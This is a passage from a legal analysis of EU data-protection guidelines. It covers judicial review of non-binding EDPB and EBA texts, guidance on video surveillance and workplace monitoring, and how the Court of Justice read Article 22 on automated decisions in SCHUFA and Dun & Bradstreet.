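The EU treaties allow an action for annulment, a direct request to the EU's courts to strike down a measure, only if the measure is meant to have binding legal effects. Belgium challenged a 2014 Commission recommendation on online gambling, arguing that the text was really a "hidden directive" and that the Dutch and German versions used mandatory language.

In *Belgium v Commission* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed Belgium's case against the Commission. It held that recommendations give an institution "a power to exhort and to persuade", not a power to bind. The Court allowed an exception for a text whose content shows that it is not a "genuine recommendation". This gives regulators a reason to write "should" instead of "must", although a company that fears a fine may treat the two words much the same.

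French banks found an indirect way to challenge EU guidelines. In 2016 the European Banking Authority (EBA) issued guidelines on how banks design and sell retail products, and the French banking regulator announced that it complied with them. The French Banking Federation (FBF) challenged that announcement before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, arguing that the EBA had no power to write the guidelines. The Conseil d'État referred the matter to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

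The Court of Justice held in 2021 that the federation could not have sued the EBA directly. A national court may still ask whether a guideline is valid, and EU law does not require the challenger to be directly and individually affected. The review must be "stringent", because an agency may issue guidelines only within the powers the legislature has given it. The Court's adviser had recommended declaring the guidelines invalid (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Bobek*, 2021), but the judges upheld them. The case note *Case C-911/19 Fédération Bancaire Française* calls the reasoning "rather ambiguous", because the Court reviewed a text it had just found not to be binding.

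The indirect route also depends on the national judge. Quelhas reports in *The hazards of ESAs guidelines judicial review* that the federation later brought another case against EBA guidelines, and this time the Conseil d'État did not refer it. A challenge to an EDPB guideline might be harder still, because the EBA's powers cover a list of specific banking laws, whereas the EDPB may address any question about the application of the GDPR. A challenger would struggle to show that the EDPB had chosen a subject outside its powers, and would more likely have to argue that it had misread the law.

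Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, nevertheless tried a direct action. It had offered European users a choice between agreeing to personalised advertising and paying for a version without it. Authorities in Norway, the Netherlands and Hamburg asked the EDPB for an opinion on such "consent or pay" models. In April 2024 the EDPB answered that, in most cases, large platforms could not obtain valid consent by offering only those two options.

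According to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 27 June 2024* (2024), Meta argued that the opinion created an obligation "nowhere to be found in the GDPR", and that the EDPB was partial and had denied Meta a hearing. Meta also argued that the GDPR gave the EDPB more power than the *Meroni* and *Romano* principles allow. These principles come from older case law and limit the discretion and rule-making power that EU bodies may receive. In *Case before the General Court of the European Union* (2024), the legal service of the Council of the European Union thought the Council should join the case to defend the contested provision.

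The General Court dismissed Meta's action on 29 April 2025 without deciding whether the EDPB had read the GDPR correctly. Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider, Issue 133* quotes the court's finding that the opinion "does not produce binding legal effects vis-à-vis third parties". Meta's claim for compensation also failed, partly because a non-binding text could not be a sufficiently direct cause of the revenue loss Meta expected. Meta appealed in July 2025, according to LexisNexis' *Meta appeals to CJEU against General Court order deeming challenge to EDPB* (2025). MLex's *Meta's appeal over 'consent or pay' rejection published by top EU Court* (2025) reports Meta's complaint of "contradictory and insufficient reasoning". The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the appeal by early December 2026.

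WhatsApp had more success, because it challenged a binding EDPB decision. The General Court had rejected its case in December 2022 on the ground that the decision was only an intermediate step, and told WhatsApp to challenge the Irish authority's final decision in a national court. On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice disagreed. According to the press release, *GDPR* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), the EDPB's decision left the Irish authority no discretion over the points it settled, so WhatsApp could challenge the decision directly. The case went back to the General Court, which does not appear to have ruled on the merits yet.

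National authorities can also sue over binding decisions. The Irish authority sued after the EDPB told it to widen its investigations into Meta's services, and it lost in January 2025, according to the National Law Review's *CJEU Upholds EDPB's Authority to Order Broader Investigations in Cross-Border Cases*.

### Legislation without accountability

Barczentewicz, in *Meta v EDPB and what really needs to change in the GDPR*, accuses the EDPB of "quasi-legislation without accountability, transparency, and adequate judicial control". He argues that national authorities often treat the EDPB's advice as mandatory and companies have to adapt to it, yet the advice cannot be challenged in the EU's courts because it is not binding. In his view, the "consent or pay" opinion is a prime example because it pressed large platforms to consider a free alternative that the GDPR does not require.

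Barczentewicz's description of the incentives is convincing, although he is a committed opponent of the EDPB's approach, which he calls "privacy fundamentalism", and does not count how often authorities treat guidelines as mandatory. The General Court also read the opinion as calling for a careful look at each case, not as a general ban. He wrote before the WhatsApp judgment, which allowed direct challenges to binding decisions, as he had hoped. The judgment did not allow such challenges to guidelines, so his main complaint still applies.

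One reply is that data protection authorities need independence from ministers because they supervise governments as well as companies. The Court of Justice considered in *Commission v Germany* (2010) whether such independence is democratic. It held that it does not cut an authority off from parliament, because parliament or the government can appoint the authority's leadership, a statute defines its powers, and it can be required to report to parliament. The EDPB likewise sends an annual report to the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission.

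This works better as a defence of decisions in individual cases than of general guidelines. Independence does not give an authority a mandate to choose between 0.75 and 0.80. Legislatures can override a guideline by passing a law, as the Court noted in *FBF*, but that is weak protection if legislation takes as long as Zuiderveen Borgesius supposes. Slow legislation strengthens the case for guidelines and also lets a bad one stay in place longer. A more political body could write the guidelines instead. The AI Act, for example, lets the Commission issue guidelines, but the Commission is open to the pressures that independence is supposed to prevent.

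Consultation is a better answer, at least in principle. Anyone could comment on the guidelines about the Digital Services Act, and the EDPB received 33 contributions. Business sent 18 of them (55%), with 12 from business associations and 6 from companies. Non-governmental organisations sent five, public authorities four, academic or research institutions four, and a professional association and a private individual one each.

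These figures do not prove that companies got what they wanted, because consultation responses are not counted as votes, and one well-argued letter can have more influence than ten that repeat each other. The EDPB made some changes that companies would welcome, such as the one on children's ages, and at least one that privacy groups would welcome, the limit on profiling. Companies also had good reason to respond, since the guidelines regulated them. Still, only one private individual responded, although a law on online platforms affects almost everyone in the EU.

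The imbalance could be worse for guidelines on AI discrimination. A bank knows that a threshold for approval ratios will cost it money, but applicants rejected by its software are unlikely to hear that a regulator is consulting on the subject. Equality bodies and civil-rights organisations could speak for them, but only if they have the staff to read technical drafts. A regulator that wants the applicants' side would have to ask for it.

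The cases show that court review is still available but slow. The French banks waited three years and eight months from their first application to the judgment in *FBF*. WhatsApp waited more than four and a half years after the EDPB's decision to learn that it was allowed to sue. Foo (2026), in *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine*, reports that clarity on how the regulators calculated the penalty would allow several other appeals to progress. Lenders may have stopped using a machine-learning technique by the time a court corrects a guideline on it.

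Judicial review is also likely to correct guidelines that are too strict more often than ones that are too lenient. A tennis association, a banking federation and two services of the same technology group brought most of these cases, and they objected that the rules were too strict. A guideline that is too lenient harms people who mostly do not know about it and could not afford to sue. EU law does not stop a consumer group from arguing in a national court that a guideline is too lenient, but the case would need funding.

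France has a faster procedure for challenging its own regulators' texts. CMS's *Une recommandation de la Commission européenne constitue-t-elle un acte attaquable ?* describes two decisions of March 2016 in which the Conseil d'État agreed to hear direct challenges to non-binding texts if they have notable effects, especially economic ones, or aim to influence behaviour significantly. In 2019, the French data protection authority, CNIL, adopted guidelines on cookies that included a general ban on "cookie walls", which shut out visitors who refuse tracking. Advertising and media associations sued, and in June 2020, less than a year after CNIL adopted the guidelines, the Conseil d'État annulled the ban because CNIL could not impose it through a non-binding text. The rest of the guidelines largely survived. A legislature could allow the same direct challenges to guidelines on AI discrimination,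 though regulators would then spend more time defending them.

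## Guidelines on video surveillance and workplace monitoring

Most people who read a guideline want to know what they may do. Video surveillance and workplace monitoring are a good test of whether guidelines make this clear, because European regulators have written about both for more than twenty years and the statutes contain little on either.

The GDPR has no article on cameras, though it requires a risk assessment before anyone systematically monitors a public area on a large scale. Article 88 lets member states adopt their own rules on employees' data, with particular regard to monitoring systems at work, but it does not specify which monitoring is lawful. The modernised Convention 108 is even more general. Anyone who wants to install a camera therefore has to work from general terms such as "necessary" and "legitimate interest".

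### A shopkeeper after a burglary

Suppose burglars force the back door of a small bicycle shop one night and take stock worth €6,000. The owner wants three cameras: one on the back door, one over the till, and one above the front entrance that would also film the pavement. The supplier offers software that compares customers' faces with pictures of known thieves.

Under the GDPR alone, the shop owner can film without consent if her cameras pass the legitimate-interest test that the Dutch tennis association faced. Protecting stock is plainly a legitimate interest, but the GDPR does not settle whether one burglary makes three cameras necessary or whether a steel door would be enough. It lists what she must tell people, including the purpose, the storage period and their rights, but not how to tell a customer who stops in briefly to buy a bicycle pump. She must delete the footage once it is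 no longer necessary, which could mean after a day or after a year. The GDPR is clearest about facial recognition, because it prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless a listed exception applies.

The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 4/2004 on the Processing of Personal Data* (2004), usually called WP89, interpreted the 1995 directive. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020) interpret the GDPR.

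The EDPB wants shop owners who use cameras to have evidence of a real danger. A burglary counts, and the owner should record the date, the method, the loss and any criminal charges. An owner who has had no trouble yet can point to damage in neighbouring shops or to local statistics, but national crime figures alone are not enough. Owners should also check periodically, perhaps once a year, whether they still need the cameras.

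An owner who wants to install cameras must first consider less intrusive measures. In 2004 the Working Party accepted cameras only where measures such as armoured doors or better lighting "prove clearly insufficient and/or inapplicable". The EDPB applies a milder test, which is whether other means could reasonably achieve the purpose, and it mentions fences, patrols, locks and tamper-proof windows. Neither text specifies whether a steel door is enough, and the EDPB leaves the owner to assess that "on a case-by-case basis".

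The EDPB is more helpful about when and where to film. Running cameras at night and outside working hours is usually enough to protect property, and filming should normally stop at the property boundary. The camera on the back door can therefore run at night. To film the till all day, the owner would need a reason other than a night-time burglary, such as repeated shoplifting. The front camera needs a different angle or a mask that blocks out the pavement, unless she can show that protecting the shop requires filming its immediate surroundings.

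The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so it may not apply to a shopkeeper who lives above her shop and puts a camera on her own front door. WP89 seemed to leave a camera that served one family and watched a single door, landing or parking space outside the earlier directive, although it warned that neighbours had rights under other laws. The firmest part of the guidance on households comes from the EU's Court of Justice, which held in *Ryneš* (2014) that a home camera continuously recording even part of a public space is not purely personal. The EDPB applies this to a fenced garden, which the family may film as long as the camera shows no street or neighbouring property. For cameras inside a home, it weighs several factors instead.

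### Signs, storage and faces

The EDPB allows a shop owner to give the required information in two layers. A sign at about eye level, which people can read before they enter the filmed area, gives the purpose of the filming, the owner's identity, people's rights and anything that might surprise them. A sheet at the till contains the rest. An owner could set this up in an afternoon, and the EDPB supplies a model sign. It rejects "for your safety" as too vague a purpose. If the sign mentions no storage period, people should be able to trust that nobody is recording them.

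The EDPB guidelines give specific periods for storing footage. The EDPB reasons that people usually notice damage within one or two days, so operators should delete most footage after a few days, ideally automatically. For a small shop, 24 hours is normally enough. The longer an operator keeps footage, "especially when beyond 72 hours", the more justification it must give. WP89 had set the maximum at a week, while the Danish and Swedish authorities at the time accepted up to 30 days.

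The shop owner may keep footage for more than 72 hours if she can justify it. If the shop closes at 6 p.m. on Saturday and opens at 9 a.m. on Monday, nobody sees the back door for 39 hours, and a system that deletes footage after 24 hours will already have erased Saturday night. Over Easter, from Thursday evening to Tuesday morning, the gap is 111 hours. The EDPB accepts closed weekends and longer holidays as reasons to keep footage longer, so the owner can defend a longer period in both cases. She would need a much better explanation for keeping everything for a month. Like the American four-fifths rule, the 72-hour threshold mainly determines who has to justify their practice.

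The guidelines come close to prohibiting face recognition. To spot a known thief, a shop owner's software has to scan everyone who walks in, and the EDPB treats each scan as biometric data even if the system deletes it at once. Private companies will in most cases need explicit consent from everyone the camera captures. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hotel may not use face recognition to identify VIP guests who have agreed to it unless all the other guests have agreed too. A thief will not consent, and the shop owner may not turn away customers who refuse, so she cannot lawfully use the software unless another exception applies. Police use of such software falls under a separate directive.

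The guidelines leave unclear when a shop owner may keep filming a customer who objects. People may object for reasons relating to their own situation, and the owner must then stop filming them unless she has "compelling legitimate grounds". Without such grounds, the EDPB considers filming lawful only if she can stop the camera immediately on request, or if she controls the area closely enough to get each person's approval before they enter. Few shops could do either, so for most the answer depends on whether preventing burglary is "compelling", a term the EDPB expressly declines to define. Its example of a company that may refuse an objection involves an internal investigation already under way.

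The owner must also check national law, which the guidelines do not cover. The Working Party reported in 2004 that Denmark generally prohibited private cameras aimed at public streets, and that Sweden normally required a permit but exempted shops and banks. It also complained of "over-detailed provisions" in national laws. Regulators dealing with cameras therefore faced both vague law and detailed rules that differed between some member states.

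The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2009) described a realistic aim for such texts in draft camera guidelines for the EU's own institutions. They should be flexible but also give certainty about the uses that the regulator is "likely to find objectionable". Businesses seem to want such guidance. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's association, wrote in its *Response to EDPB consultation on video devices* (2019) that cameras created uncertainty, particularly for smaller businesses. It welcomed the EDPB's work but also asked for simpler readings of the GDPR. An industry association has its own reasons for wanting simpler rules, but the bicycle shop shows that the uncertainty is real.

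### Why employees' consent rarely counts

Suppose the owner asks both employees to sign a form agreeing to the camera over the till. Their consent is valid under the GDPR only if they give it freely, and the GDPR does not list the situations in which an employee is free to refuse.

The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 8/2001 on the processing of personal data in the employment context*, known as WP48, addresses when a worker's consent is valid under the 1995 directive, which required consent to be free. Consent is invalid if refusing could harm the worker. It is also invalid when an employer makes it a condition of getting the job, because the applicant can refuse only by giving up the job. This is even clearer if all employers in the field impose the same condition. An employer should rely on consent only where the worker has a genuine choice and can later withdraw consent without being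 harmed.

The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* (2017), or WP249, took the same position, and the EDPB has since applied it to cameras. The EDPB extends the reasoning to a sports club that films a whole team to analyse its technique, because a player may agree only for fear of letting the others down. The shop owner's form is therefore probably worthless. She has to show that she needs to film the till and that doing so is fair to the people who work there.

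This guidance adds a good deal to the words "freely given". An employer can apply it without a lawyer, and it removes the easiest way around the other requirements. Even valid consent would not solve everything, because under WP48 the information an employer holds about a worker can be excessive even if the worker volunteered it.

WP48 also answers some small, practical questions. An employer may ask applicants for certain jobs whether they have a car and a driving licence, but not what colour the car is. Several authorities thought that employers should ask only the successful applicant for a social insurance number. Employers should delete the details of an annual appraisal after two or three years at most. The Working Party addressed the larger question of how much an employer may ask only by example, saying that a security supervisor at the European Investment Bank must accept more questions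 than someone who works in the bank's cafeteria.

### Messages, vehicles and faces at work

WP249 applies the law to nine kinds of situation, from recruitment to sending staff data abroad. It covers freelancers as well as people with employment contracts.

In one example, an employer wants to decrypt all internet traffic to look for malicious software. The Working Party accepts the aim but considers it disproportionate to monitor everything staff do online. The employer should look for less invasive methods, avoid permanent logs and consider exempting visits to banking and health websites. If blocking a website would prevent misuse, the employer should block it instead of monitoring who visits it. Software that checks outgoing email for leaks should warn the sender before the message goes, so that they can cancel it. The Working Party considers employers very unlikely to have a legal basis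 for recording the keystrokes, mouse movements or webcam pictures of people who work from home.

Similar guidance applies to location data. An employee who may use a company car privately should in principle be able to switch off tracking, for instance when driving to a doctor. The employer will probably have no legal basis for tracking the car outside working hours. If the concern is theft, the system could reveal the car's location only once the car leaves a wide area, such as a region or country.

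Some of the examples are more useful than the ban on cameras in toilets, because a manager could easily guess the answer wrong. A transport company may not put cameras in its lorries' cabins to improve its drivers' skills, even if the system keeps only the moments around a sudden brake or swerve, because automatic emergency braking and lane warnings can prevent accidents with less intrusion. A delivery company may not send customers the courier's name and photograph. An employer who gives staff fitness trackers may not see the health data, even as aggregate figures, because someone could still pick out individuals, even in a workforce of more than a thousand.

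The Working Party considers it generally unlawful to analyse workers' facial expressions by computer. It tells employers to refrain from facial recognition, apart from "fringe exceptions" that it does not describe.

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2015)5* (2015) covers much the same ground. The *Explanatory Memorandum to Recommendation CM/Rec(2015)5* (2015) says the aim is to "make Convention 108's broad principles meaningful" in employment, which is close to Zuiderveen Borgesius's argument for guidelines. Some of the recommendation's principles are stricter than the EU texts. Under the recommendation, employers should never monitor private electronic messages at work, and should not introduce systems whose direct and main purpose is to monitor employees' behaviour. Like WP249, it opposes asking applicants for access to what they share with others on social networks.

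Both bodies want employers to involve staff. Under the recommendation, employers should consult employees' representatives before introducing monitoring. The Working Party suggests that a representative sample of employees assess whether monitoring is necessary and whether the policy is clear, since IT staff often write such policies with security in mind. This suggestion is not binding, although some countries' laws require a works council's approval. Consultation brings in people who know what the monitoring would record, although it does not turn "necessary" into a rule.

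### The Strasbourg court's judgments

The European Court of Human Rights has dealt with the same practices under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence. In the leading case, *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a Romanian company asked Mr Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, to open a Yahoo Messenger account for customers' enquiries. It banned personal use of its computers, monitored his messages for a time and dismissed him for breaking the ban.

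In January 2016 a seven-judge chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found no violation in the monitoring of an employee's electronic communications in Romania. WP249 cited that judgment and its dissenting opinion in June 2017, while recommending much tighter limits on monitoring. That September the Grand Chamber, the court's highest formation, reversed the result by eleven votes to six because the Romanian courts had not adequately protected the employee's private life and correspondence (European Court of Human Rights, *Monitoring of an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach*, 2017). The regulators had been stricter than the court for a few months, until the court moved towards their position.

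The Grand Chamber gave national courts a list of factors, which Ropes & Gray's *The European Court of Human Rights sets out criteria for lawful monitoring* (2017) reproduces. The factors include whether the employer gave notice, how far the monitoring went, whether the employer had legitimate reasons, whether a less intrusive method existed and how the monitoring affected the employee. In its questions and answers on the case, the European Court of Human Rights (2020) adds that the notice should come in advance and be "clear about the nature of the monitoring".

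This is less specific than the guidance. The court did not ban any form of monitoring, whereas the recommendation rules out all monitoring of private messages and WP249 recommends blocking over monitoring. Chatzinikolaou (2017) warned soon after the judgment that employees should not feel safe without looking at the court's reasons for finding a violation.

*López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019) supports that caution. A supermarket manager noticed that stock worth thousands of euros was disappearing each month. The company installed visible cameras at the doors and hidden ones aimed at the tills, and told staff only about the visible ones. After ten days of filming, it had evidence of theft and dismissed a number of employees. The Grand Chamber found no violation of Article 8, by fourteen votes to three. It applied the factors from *Bărbulescu* but treated advance notice as one among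 several. A slight suspicion would not have been enough, but the company reasonably suspected serious misconduct, had suffered large losses, and filmed for a short time in an area open to customers.

WP48 requires employers to tell workers that surveillance exists and what it is for. Under WP89, a camera symbol on the wall does not give staff enough notice. They should also know how long the employer keeps recordings and when managers will look at them. Employers should not use footage collected to guard against serious offences to punish minor breaches of discipline.

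The judgment does not make these passages wrong, because the court decides whether a state has met the minimum that human rights require, and data-protection law can demand more. The judges noted that the employees could have complained to the Spanish data protection authority about the missing notice. If the bicycle shop's owner suspects one of her employees, she cannot rely on *López Ribalda* alone to justify hiding a camera above the till.

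### Newer rules on algorithmic management

Employers increasingly use software to assign shifts, score performance and suspend accounts, a practice known as algorithmic management. EU legislators have written some of the detailed rules for this practice themselves. The Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, covers companies such as delivery and taxi apps. These companies may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect data on workers when they are not working or offering to work.

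The AI Act prohibits systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices give examples of what the ban does and does not cover. A call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but the ban does not cover using the same software on customers. WP249 had discouraged analysing workers' expressions seven years before the legislature prohibited it.

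### Which passages are rules

The guidance on cameras and work contains passages that decide a case outright, presumptions with exceptions, restatements of the statute, and passages that return the question to the reader:

| What the passage does | Cameras | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Decides the case | No cameras in a restaurant's toilets | No employer access to health data from fitness trackers |
| Creates a presumption | Filming stops at the property boundary, and storage beyond 72 hours needs stronger reasons | Employees' consent is invalid, and employers should not use facial recognition |
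| Repeats the statute | Keep footage no longer than necessary | Monitoring must be proportionate and transparent |
| Leaves it to the case | Whether better locks would be enough | How much an employer may ask an applicant |

The presumptions are the most useful part of the guidance, because an owner can learn from them what to do in an ordinary case and what she must prove if hers is different. The guidance is least specific about the central question of whether an employer's or shopkeeper's interest outweighs other people's rights. The EDPB insists on deciding this afresh each time and warns that "comparing similar cases to one another is insufficient". Yet its guidelines contain more than thirty examples, and a lawyer will naturally compare a client's case with them. An owner whose situation matches an example has a good argument, though it may not succeed.

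Guidelines therefore turn part of a broad standard into usable rules. They do this best for practical questions, such as where to hang a sign or how soon a shopkeeper notices a broken window. A company weighing its security against people's privacy gets a method for doing so, and sometimes a close example.

### What the texts contain on discrimination

Employers must process personal data lawfully, and in WP48 the Working Party took this to include compliance with other laws, such as a ban on discrimination in employment. An employer who uses personal data to discriminate can therefore breach data-protection law as well. The Working Party also noted that several countries let employers process data on ethnic origin to ensure equal treatment. Without such data, an employer cannot compare how its systems treat different ethnic groups.

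The later employment texts add little. The Council of Europe recommendation allows employers to process sensitive data only in particular cases and with safeguards against risks including discrimination. It also gives employees a right to learn the reasoning behind data processing when the employer applies the results to them. WP249's chapter on risks covers constant tracking and the pressure on whistleblowers, but not discrimination, even though an employer who searches applicants' social media may well learn their religion or ethnic origin.

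In 2004, the Working Party wanted to prohibit filming people exclusively because of their racial origin, religion, political opinions, union membership or sexual habits. The word "exclusively" makes this prohibition narrow. A shop that points its cameras mainly at Roma customers and cites past thefts as a further reason might not be covered. The Working Party also feared that software which raises an alarm at "abnormal" behaviour could discriminate, and it wanted a person involved where a system picks out suspects by features such as skin colour.

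By 2020 the EDPB could cite research showing that facial recognition performs differently across ages, genders and ethnicities. The EDPB requires organisations to assess regularly whether their use of biometric data is still relevant and their safeguards sufficient. It does not specify a test, an acceptable error rate or a limit on differences between groups.

In another example from the guidelines, a shop uses cameras to sort customers by sex and age and shows them different advertisements. Because the system does not identify anyone, the EDPB does not apply the GDPR's strict conditions for special categories of data, although the rest of the GDPR still applies. Sex is a protected characteristic in discrimination law but not a special category under the GDPR. A system that offered men and women different prices could therefore avoid those conditions and still discriminate.

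## Guidelines on automated decisions and profiling under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, if these have legal effects for them or affect them to a similarly significant degree. Profiling means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person. The article covers a bank that refuses loans automatically and an employer whose software filters job applicants, so it is the part of data-protection law closest to the problem of AI discrimination.

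Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and its effect is legal or similarly significant. The GDPR defines profiling but none of these terms.

An organisation needs an exception under Article 22 to make a decision about a person solely by automated means if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The article allows such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Decisions that use special categories of data also require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

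Recital 71, a passage in the GDPR's preamble that helps to interpret Article 22, gives two examples of automated decisions: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. It also mentions a right to an explanation, which Article 22 does not. Under the recital, organisations should prevent discriminatory effects based on ethnic origin, political opinion, religion, union membership, genetic or health status, or sexual orientation, but the list does not include sex.

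### The Working Party's interpretation

The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), usually called WP251, interpret each of these terms. The final version dates from 6 February 2018, a few months before the GDPR began to apply.

The Working Party read Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects, although the word "right" suggests that people must object before the article protects them. It argued that the exception for explicit consent would otherwise make little sense, because nobody can both consent and object to the same processing. If people had to object first, an objection would also amount to a request for human intervention, so anyone could defeat the contract exception by objecting. The GDPR's chapter on rights also includes duties that organisations must fulfil without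 being asked, such as the duty to inform people.

These are good arguments, though the plain wording of the article supports the opposite reading. The difference matters most to people who do not know that a computer rejected them, because a prohibition protects them even though they cannot object.

An organisation cannot avoid the prohibition by adding a person who approves whatever the computer proposes. Under WP251, the reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how far people are involved and at what stage. A lender can apply these criteria to its own staff fairly easily, but the guidelines do not specify how long a review should take or how often a reviewer would normally disagree with the computer.

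The Working Party admitted that it was difficult to be precise about significant effects, so it gave examples. Legal effects include the cancellation of a contract, the refusal of child benefit and the denial of entry to a country. Decisions about credit, health care, jobs and university places could have similarly significant effects. Most targeted advertising, such as a fashion advertisement for women aged 25 to 35 in Brussels, does not. Repeated advertisements for high-interest loans could have such an effect if they target someone in financial difficulty.

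Different prices could also have a significant effect if, for example, "prohibitively high prices" keep someone from buying. This example would not clearly cover the customers of Princeton Review, the tutoring company whose prices varied by area. Its highest price was about 27% above its lowest, and many families could still pay it. Article 22 might therefore not apply to a pricing system that disadvantages an ethnic group, even if discrimination law does.

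WP251 gives a hypothetical example that is closer to the problem of proxies. A credit card company lowers a customer's limit because of the behavior of other people who live in the same area and shop at the same stores. The Working Party thought this could be a significant effect, since the customer loses an opportunity because of what others did. It added that similar data might, in other contexts, help people without a credit history get a loan.

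The guidelines are strict about the contract exception. An automated decision is not "necessary" if an effective and less intrusive method exists. But an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications may need a computer to remove the irrelevant ones.

### Bias checks and sensitive data

The Working Party told organisations to check their data frequently for bias and to correct any prejudicial elements, including over-reliance on correlations. Organisations should repeat these checks while the system is running and use the results in its design. An annex on good practice also recommends audits of the algorithm, independent audits where decisions have a high impact, and contractual assurances from outside suppliers that they have tested their software.

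This is sensible advice, but it does not define bias. The American four-fifths rule specifies which rates an employer should compare and which ratio should cause concern. An organisation that follows WP251 could choose its own measure and test its system every month without knowing whether the result is acceptable.

The guidelines are more useful on inferred sensitive data. They treat a sensitive characteristic that a company infers as special category data, just as if the user had supplied it. They cite a study that combined Facebook "likes" with limited survey information and correctly predicted users' ethnic origin 95% of the time. A company that makes such an inference and uses it in an automated decision must therefore meet the stricter conditions. It is less clear whether a postcode counts as special category data when the system never infers anyone's ethnic origin from it.

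WP251 also applies the general principle of fairness. In one example, a data broker sorts consumers into groups with names such as "Ethnic Second-City Strugglers" and sells the profiles to companies that offer expensive loans. This practice breaches the principle whether or not Article 22 applies.

### The credit score in SCHUFA

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). Until then, for almost six years, organisations could rely only on the guidelines and on interpretations by national authorities and courts.

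The CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from the agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete some that she considered wrong.

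SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018, and the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

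The CJEU held that it could, if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It reached this answer in three steps:

- Decision: the term is broad enough to include the result of a calculation of someone's creditworthiness.
- Solely automated processing: SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and a computer produced the score.
- Significant effect: according to the Wiesbaden court, a bank that received too low a score refused the loan "in almost all cases".

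The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score under the rules on automated decisions. The bank would have to, but it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score, so OQ could have been left without an explanation from either company.

The judgment also confirmed the Working Party's reading of Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not people invoke it. The Court did not cite WP251 on this point, so the judgment is not evidence that the guidelines influenced the judges.

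"Draws strongly" is a broad standard. A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score meets it, but the CJEU did not say what happens if a lender refuses 70% of them. The court also did not examine what bank staff did with the score, because it treated the agency's scoring as the automated decision.

OQ did not win outright, because SCHUFA could still rely on a German law that authorises scoring if that law meets the GDPR's conditions. The Court left this question to the judges in Wiesbaden, who had serious doubts. The German law prohibits the use of scores calculated exclusively from address data, one of the best-known proxies. This rule is easy to satisfy, because a bank that scores people by postcode and income does not rely exclusively on addresses, even if the postcode determines the result in most cases.

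### The explanation in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment had found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK wanted to know how the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had made the assessment.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK an explanation, and in October 2019 a federal court agreed that the agency had not explained enough. The agency had told her that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. The information it sent her also suggested that her credit was very good, which did not fit the refusal. Vienna's city administration declined to enforce the court's decision, and CK sued again.

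The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the personal data behind each factor (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals that led to each value. The expert thought the agency should also give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

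In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form that the person can understand. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court said that the Vienna court hearing the case could find it sufficient for Dun & Bradstreet to tell the person it had assessed how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

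Such an explanation might be that the phone company would have accepted her if she had lived at the same address for three years instead of one. This is more useful to most people than a formula. If the agency used a customer's sex, and changing only that would have changed the result, the explanation could also reveal direct discrimination. But the Court did not require companies to test that change, and a company has little reason to volunteer it.

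The Court also limited the use of trade secrets as a reason to refuse an explanation. An agency that believes an explanation would reveal its secrets, or other people's data, must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law could not set a general rule denying access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

A list of other people's scores could help in discrimination cases. If it also recorded each person's sex, a judge could use it to compare women's scores with men's. The expert in CK's case wanted the list to check her score, not to make that comparison, and the CJEU did not order the agency to give it to CK. This route can also be slow. In a dispute over a contract that would have cost €120 a year, CK waited more than five years after her first court victory for the ruling.

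### What the judgments did to WP251

The WP251 guidelines are not binding, but the CJEU cited them twice in Dun & Bradstreet. It adopted their view that companies should find simple ways to explain their reasons and do not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

The Court went further than the guidelines on other points:

| Question | WP251 | Court of Justice |
|---|---|---|
| Must people object before Article 22 applies? | No, it is a prohibition | Confirmed in SCHUFA |
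| Can profiling by an outside company be a "decision"? | It depends on the circumstances | Yes for a credit score on which a lender draws strongly |
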